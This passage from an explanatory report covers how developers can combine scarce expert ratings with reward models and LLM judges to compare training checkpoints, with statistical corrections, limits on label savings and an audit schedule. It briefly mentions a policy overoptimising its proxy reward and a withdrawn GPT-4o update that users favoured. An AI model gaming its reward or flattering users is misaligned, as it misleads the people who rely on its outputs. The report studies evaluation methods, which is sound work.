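Success here means the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, where 100% is the result of training directly on the expert's grades. The grading guides achieved about 35% for both models, with 50 times fewer expert grades for the stories and 30 times fewer for the experiment plans. Most of the gain came by the first revision, and later revisions added little. For the experiment plans, the method did no better than the proxy with its original instructions.

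Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's feedback worked better. For the stories, it achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert grades, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For the experiment plans, it achieved all of the improvement with 10 times fewer grades.

The explanations mattered as much as the number of grades. When Ye and Benton trained the story-grading proxy on numerical scores alone, the policy overoptimised within 200 steps after every update. A score of 60 doesn't show whether the plot or the prose was at fault, so the reward model may attribute it to the wrong feature. Experts who evaluate early checkpoints should therefore write down their reasons as well as their choices.

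The main caveat is that the study used Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the experiment plans, rather than human experts. It also covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. A human expert would be slower and less consistent, and might object to grading thousands of stories.

### The limits of experts

Even the methods that need the least data take a lot of expert time. The smallest fine-tuning setup for stories began with 3,000 graded responses. If reading and assessing a 1,000-word story took ten minutes, the grading would take 500 hours before the first update.

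Experts also disagree, especially about matters of taste. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 people who work in advertising and marketing compared ideas from 16 language models. The scores fitted to their 11,012 comparisons implied that the highest-ranked model would beat the lowest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, only about 61% of the time, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo was much older than most of the others. Two neighbouring checkpoints would probably be much closer than that, and a small panel of such experts couldn't reliably tell which was better.

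The ranking also varied by country. Participants in the United States favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower among those in Britain and Australia. The differences were modest, but a developer who hired experts from only one country might have chosen a different model. The short format, with most ideas under 50 words, may have made the models harder to tell apart. The rankings by three LLM judges correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the experts' ranking, so the judges were not an adequate substitute for the experts, even though the experts disagreed with one another.

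How a developer should handle disagreement depends on why it consulted the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under "extension", they apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers have time for, so the designers may overrule them. Under "evidence", they supply information about a fact or a community's views. Under "authority", they take part in the decision as representatives of the public.

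A member of the research team who checks whether a chatbot behaves as intended is judging on the designers' behalf, while a doctor who checks a dose is providing evidence about whether the dose is right. If two doctors disagree about the dose, at least one may be wrong, and a third opinion or a reference book can help. But when they disagree about whether a reply should include a joke, averaging their votes hides a difference in taste, and neither doctor represents the chatbot's users on that question.

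Experts and users may want different things, so the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers doesn't show whose choices would have served users better. A specialist may prefer a dense, carefully qualified answer that most readers wouldn't finish. But the users who tested the GPT-4o update liked a model that OpenAI then had to withdraw.

Coyne recommends separating the questions and choosing suitable people to answer each one. For a medical chatbot, doctors could judge accuracy, the research team could check intended behaviour, and a broad sample of users could rate tone and clarity. If the developer asks doctors only which answer they prefer overall, the reward model will learn their taste in prose along with their medical knowledge.

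## How many expert ratings are needed alongside the reward model?

A developer with expert ratings on a few hundred prompts and reward-model scores on thousands can use the ratings to estimate how far off the reward model is and correct its win rate. For two checkpoints of similar quality, this reduces the number of ratings needed only modestly. Developers save far more ratings by using the reward model to decide which checkpoints experts don't need to rate.

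### Correcting many scores with a few ratings

Suppose checkpoints A and B answer 10,000 prompts, and the reward model scores A's response higher on 58% of them. Experts compare the responses to 400 of these prompts, drawn at random, and prefer A's on 53%. On the same 400, the reward model scores A's response higher on 60%. This overstates A's win rate by 7 points, so the developer subtracts 7 from 58 and estimates that experts would prefer A's response on 51% of all 10,000 prompts.

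Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. With each verdict written as 1 for A and 0 for B,

estimate = average model verdict on all prompts + average of (expert verdict − model verdict) on the rated prompts

The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the reward model is. If the model's verdicts average m over the long run and the experts' average e, the expected value is m + (e − m) = e. For example, a reward model that always chose A would give 100% + (53% − 100%) = 53%, which is the experts' figure. The proof requires the rated prompts to be a random sample, because otherwise their average error may not be a fair estimate of the average error on all prompts.

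When there are many more unrated prompts than rated ones, the variance of the unbiased estimate is close to Var(expert verdict − model verdict)/n, where n is the number of expert ratings. If the reward model agrees with the experts on 70% of prompts, the difference is 0 on those and 1 or −1 on the rest. Its variance is then about 0.30, so 400 ratings give a standard error of 0.027. Using the 400 ratings alone would give 0.025, so at 70% agreement the corrected estimate is less precise than one that ignores the reward model. The two are equally precise at 75% agreement.

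Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the standard remedy, which gives the reward model a weight λ:

estimate = expert average on rated prompts + λ × (model average on all prompts − model average on rated prompts)

When unrated prompts are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance of the two verdicts divided by the variance of the model's verdicts, or 0.4 in this example. The estimate becomes 53% + 0.4 × (58% − 60%) = 52.2%. According to the reward model, the 400 prompts happened to favour A slightly, so the estimate moves down, but not by the full 2 points because the model is only partly informative. With the best weight, the variance is about

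σ²(1 − ρ²)/n

where σ² is the variance of the expert verdicts and ρ is the correlation between expert and model verdicts. The developer therefore needs a fraction ρ² fewer ratings for the same precision. If each checkpoint wins about half the time and the reward model's errors favour neither, ρ = 2 × agreement − 1.

| Agreement with experts | ρ | Ratings saved | Standard error with 400 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
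| No reward model | – | – | 0.025 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 4% | 0.024 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 16% | 0.023 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 49% | 0.018 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 64% | 0.015 |

At 70% agreement, the 95% interval around 52.2% runs from about 48% to 57%, so A and B could still be equally good. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 660 ratings instead of 780. Scoring more prompts would barely help, because the 10,000 prompts already reduce the number of ratings needed by 15.4%, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 16%.

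In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) applied the weighted method to win rates between chatbots. For reward models, they replaced the yes-or-no verdict with the Bradley-Terry probability. Off-the-shelf evaluators saved up to 12.2% of human ratings, and evaluators fine-tuned on ratings of other chatbots saved up to 24.8%. Under the table's assumptions, these savings correspond to agreement of about 67% and 75%. A developer can use a small pilot to estimate ρ and the likely saving before paying for the remaining ratings.

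The reward model saves few expert ratings, partly because individual human ratings are hard to predict. The researchers in the summarisation study agreed with one another 73% of the time. Even if a second researcher rated every prompt, that would reduce the ratings needed from the first by only about 21%.

The developer should also measure ρ on the comparisons it will use. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score responses to 5,000 prompts one at a time. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, because much of the overall correlation came from some prompts getting better answers than others. Squaring these correlations gives expected reductions of 22% and 7% in the number of expert ratings needed, and the lower figure is closer to what a comparison of two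 checkpoints could achieve.

### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no correction method can save more than half the labels. They consider responses that are either right or wrong, with experts labelling a random sample. If the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² is at most 0.5. They prove a similar limit for the weighted estimator when the judge gives graded scores. Comparing the judge's agreement rate with the model's accuracy is meaningful only when judging a response is about as hard as producing a good one.

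For example, suppose 90% of a checkpoint's responses are acceptable and the judge classifies 90% of all responses correctly. If all its mistakes are acceptable responses marked as unacceptable, it flags 20% of the responses, and half of those are acceptable. Here ρ² is 0.44. The judge makes as many errors as the checkpoint does, so its flags can't separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones well.

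When failures are rare, a judge can agree with the experts most of the time without reducing the number of expert ratings needed. If 95% of responses are safe and a judge flags 5% at random, it agrees with the experts about 90% of the time, but its flags are uncorrelated with theirs. The table's conversion from agreement to savings therefore doesn't apply to rare failures.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover two close checkpoints either, because the "score" is then a win rate near 50%, and a useful reward model agrees with experts more often than that. But the saving still depends on ρ², and the reward model would have to agree with the experts more than 85% of the time to save more than half the ratings.

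When Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge six chatbots that experts had compared, its judgments never doubled the effective number of ratings. On a multiple-choice test, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when strong judges evaluated the much weaker Llama-2-7B. The theoretical limit rises to a factor of four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, so a strong evaluator may save more ratings on a small chatbot than on the flagship. In earlier studies they review, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%, which saves a third of the labels.

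In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) report a much larger figure, a 14-fold reduction in cost. They compared five chatbot configurations on 4,961 prompts, with GPT-4.1-nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5 in place of human experts. They used GPT-5's scores for a small sample of one configuration's responses to fit a curve that predicts GPT-5's score from the judge's score and the response's length, then applied the curve to all five configurations. With GPT-5 labels on 5% of the prompts, this method ranked 99% of the pairs of configurations correctly. The average across all sample sizes and label fractions was 94%.

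The 14-fold figure doesn't contradict the theorem because it compares the method with having GPT-5 label every response, not with using the fewest labels that would give the same precision. The method also saves labels by assuming that a correction learned on one configuration holds for the others. That assumption failed for a configuration instructed to be unhelpful, where the corrected scores overestimated quality by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend testing the correction on 50 to 200 new labels from each configuration.

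Another way to reuse old ratings is to estimate the reward model's error rates where A is better (e_A) and where B is better (e_B), and solve the earlier win-rate formula for the true figure:

true win rate = (reported win rate − e_B) / (1 − e_A − e_B)

With both error rates at 35%, a reported 51.5% is corrected to 55%. If the developer had estimated e_B at 37%, the corrected figure would be 51.8%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of responses. On 9,999 preference pairs, Landesberg and Narayan found that a simple correction of this kind gave intervals nine times wider than their score-based method, but the simple correction was more robust when the mix of outcomes in the labelled sample differed from the mix in the test.

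### Why uncorrected scores can still screen

Even if a correction saves only 16% of the ratings, the reward model can still be useful for finding the weakest candidates, which is much easier than estimating a win rate to within a few points. In the *Causal Judge Evaluation* experiment, the uncorrected judge ordered 90.9% of the pairs correctly, even though its 95% intervals never contained the true value.

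Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that with two-level verdicts, such as right or wrong, and enough data, a judge ranks candidates correctly if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every candidate. The developer doesn't need to know those rates. With three or more levels, equal error rates don't guarantee the right order, so a screen based on a five-point scale is less certain to rank candidates correctly.

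A reward model's error rate is rarely constant across chatbots, but large differences in quality can outweigh moderate bias. The best reward model in *JuStRank* had biases with a standard deviation of 8.5 points across chatbots. If two checkpoints' win rates had independent, normally distributed biases of that size, the reward model would misorder them about 5% of the time when their true win rates were 20 points apart, and 34% of the time when they were 5 points apart. It could be used fairly safely to drop the weak candidates, but not to choose between the best two.

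Even a rough screen with the reward model saves many expert ratings. Comparing 20 candidates with the previous version on 400 prompts each takes 8,000 ratings. If the reward model first cuts the list to four, 1,600 are enough. Applying the weighted correction to those four would save only about 250 more ratings.

More verdicts from the reward model can't replace the remaining expert ratings. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated rankings that treated good and poor judges as equally reliable. As the number of comparisons grew, the intervals narrowed around biased values and contained the true values less often.

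The reward model's past errors can also show how far to trust it when experts have rated none of the new candidates. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, widen and shift the model's interval using the gaps between human and model results on earlier tasks. Suppose that in 19 earlier comparisons, the reward model's win rate ranged from 1 point below the experts' to 7 points above it. If the reward model now gives 58%, the experts' figure should lie between 51% and 59% with 90% probability, before allowing for sampling error. This assumes the new comparison is like a random draw from the same population as the old ones, which is not true of a checkpoint optimised much harder than its predecessors. A project in its second round also has too few past comparisons to use the method.

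### Which comparisons should experts rate?

A simple random sample of prompts is the easiest to analyse. For a fixed number of ratings, Landesberg and Narayan recommend spreading them over a larger set of prompts rather than labelling a small set more completely. Under their method, the developer should collect more expert labels if uncertainty about the correction accounts for over half the variance, and more prompts if it accounts for less than a fifth.

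Dividing the prompts into strata, such as topics, guarantees enough ratings in each. Suppose 80% of prompts are ordinary requests, where the reward model agrees with experts 80% of the time, and 20% are medical questions, where it does no better than chance. The best division of 400 ratings for estimating the overall win rate assigns 95 to medical questions, only slightly more than the 80 in a proportional sample. The developer may still want 150 medical ratings to learn which checkpoint gives better medical answers. The overall estimate must then weight each topic by its real share of prompts.

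If experts rate only the pairs on which two automatic evaluators disagree, the sample is biased, though these pairs are often the most instructive to read and the most useful for retraining. Suppose the reward model and an LLM judge disagree on 2,000 of 10,000 prompts, and the reward model overstates checkpoint A's win rate by 20 points on those prompts and by 2 points on the other 8,000. The overall error is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 5.6 points, so a reward-model win rate of 55% should be corrected to 49.4%. A developer who had checked only the disputed pairs would subtract 20 points and get 35%.

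To sample disputed pairs more heavily without this bias, the developer divides each rated difference by the probability of having chosen that prompt:

correction = (1/N) × sum of (expert verdict − model verdict) / probability of selection

Here N is the total number of prompts, 10,000. If experts rate 200 of the disputed pairs and 200 of the undisputed ones, the selection probabilities are 10% and 2.5%, so each disputed rating counts for 10 prompts and each undisputed rating for 40. This gives the right average correction of −5.6 points. Weighting cannot correct a sample that leaves out the undisputed pairs. Errors that both evaluators share, like the mistake that Haiku and Flash-Lite both made in Han and Kim's study, occur only in those pairs.

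### An illustrative schedule for four rounds

The following example schedule for a hypothetical project is based on the evidence but has not been tested. The developer trains six candidates in round one and 20 in each later round. In each comparison, experts judge a candidate against the previous version, or against the starting model in round one. A full comparison covers six candidates, with 400 random prompts for each.

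The developer ranks with a held-out reward model and keeps it fixed between rounds, so that it doesn't need a new validation each time.

| Round | Role of the reward model | What experts compare | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores all six candidates but has no say | All six | 2,400 |
| 2 | If it passed the test, cuts 20 candidates to two | Both finalists, plus 200 audit pairs | 1,000 |
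| 3 | The same | The same | 1,000 |
| 4, before release | Proposes four finalists | Those four and two chosen at random from the rest, plus 200 audit pairs | 2,600 |

The test applies the criteria from the earlier validation design to the round-one comparisons. For screening, it also requires the experts' favourite to be among the reward model's top two. If the reward model fails, round two is another full comparison.

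For the audit, the developer draws 200 prompts at random and pairs each with a random candidate that the reward model rejected. If the average difference between expert and model verdicts has moved by more than about 8 points since round one, the change is unlikely to be due to chance. The audit tests the reward model as a whole, but about 11 comparisons per rejected candidate are too few to show whether the screen dropped the best one.

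Five events bring back a full comparison of six finalists, chosen as in round four:

- **A new evaluator.** The developer replaces the held-out reward model or starts using an LLM judge. Even a stronger judge needs a new test. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), stronger judges were less biased, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger ones, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places.
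- **A new domain.** The chatbot starts to serve a language, subject or type of user that the expert sample didn't cover.
- **A jump in KL divergence or length.** A candidate has moved twice as far from the starting model as any that experts have rated, or its responses are 25% longer. A related warning sign, from Landesberg and Narayan, is more than 5% of scores falling outside the range of the labelled responses.
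- **A failed audit.** The average difference has moved by more than the 8 points.
- **A release.** The public will use the chosen checkpoint.

The 8, 25% and factor of two are starting values, which the developer should adjust as expert ratings accumulate.

If none of the first four events occurs, the schedule takes 7,000 expert comparisons. Comparing all 66 candidates in full would take 26,400. A jump in length in round three would add 1,600, because experts would compare six finalists instead of two. At 70% agreement, the developer could use the weighted correction to cut roughly another 1,000 ratings over the four rounds, or keep those ratings and get slightly narrower intervals.
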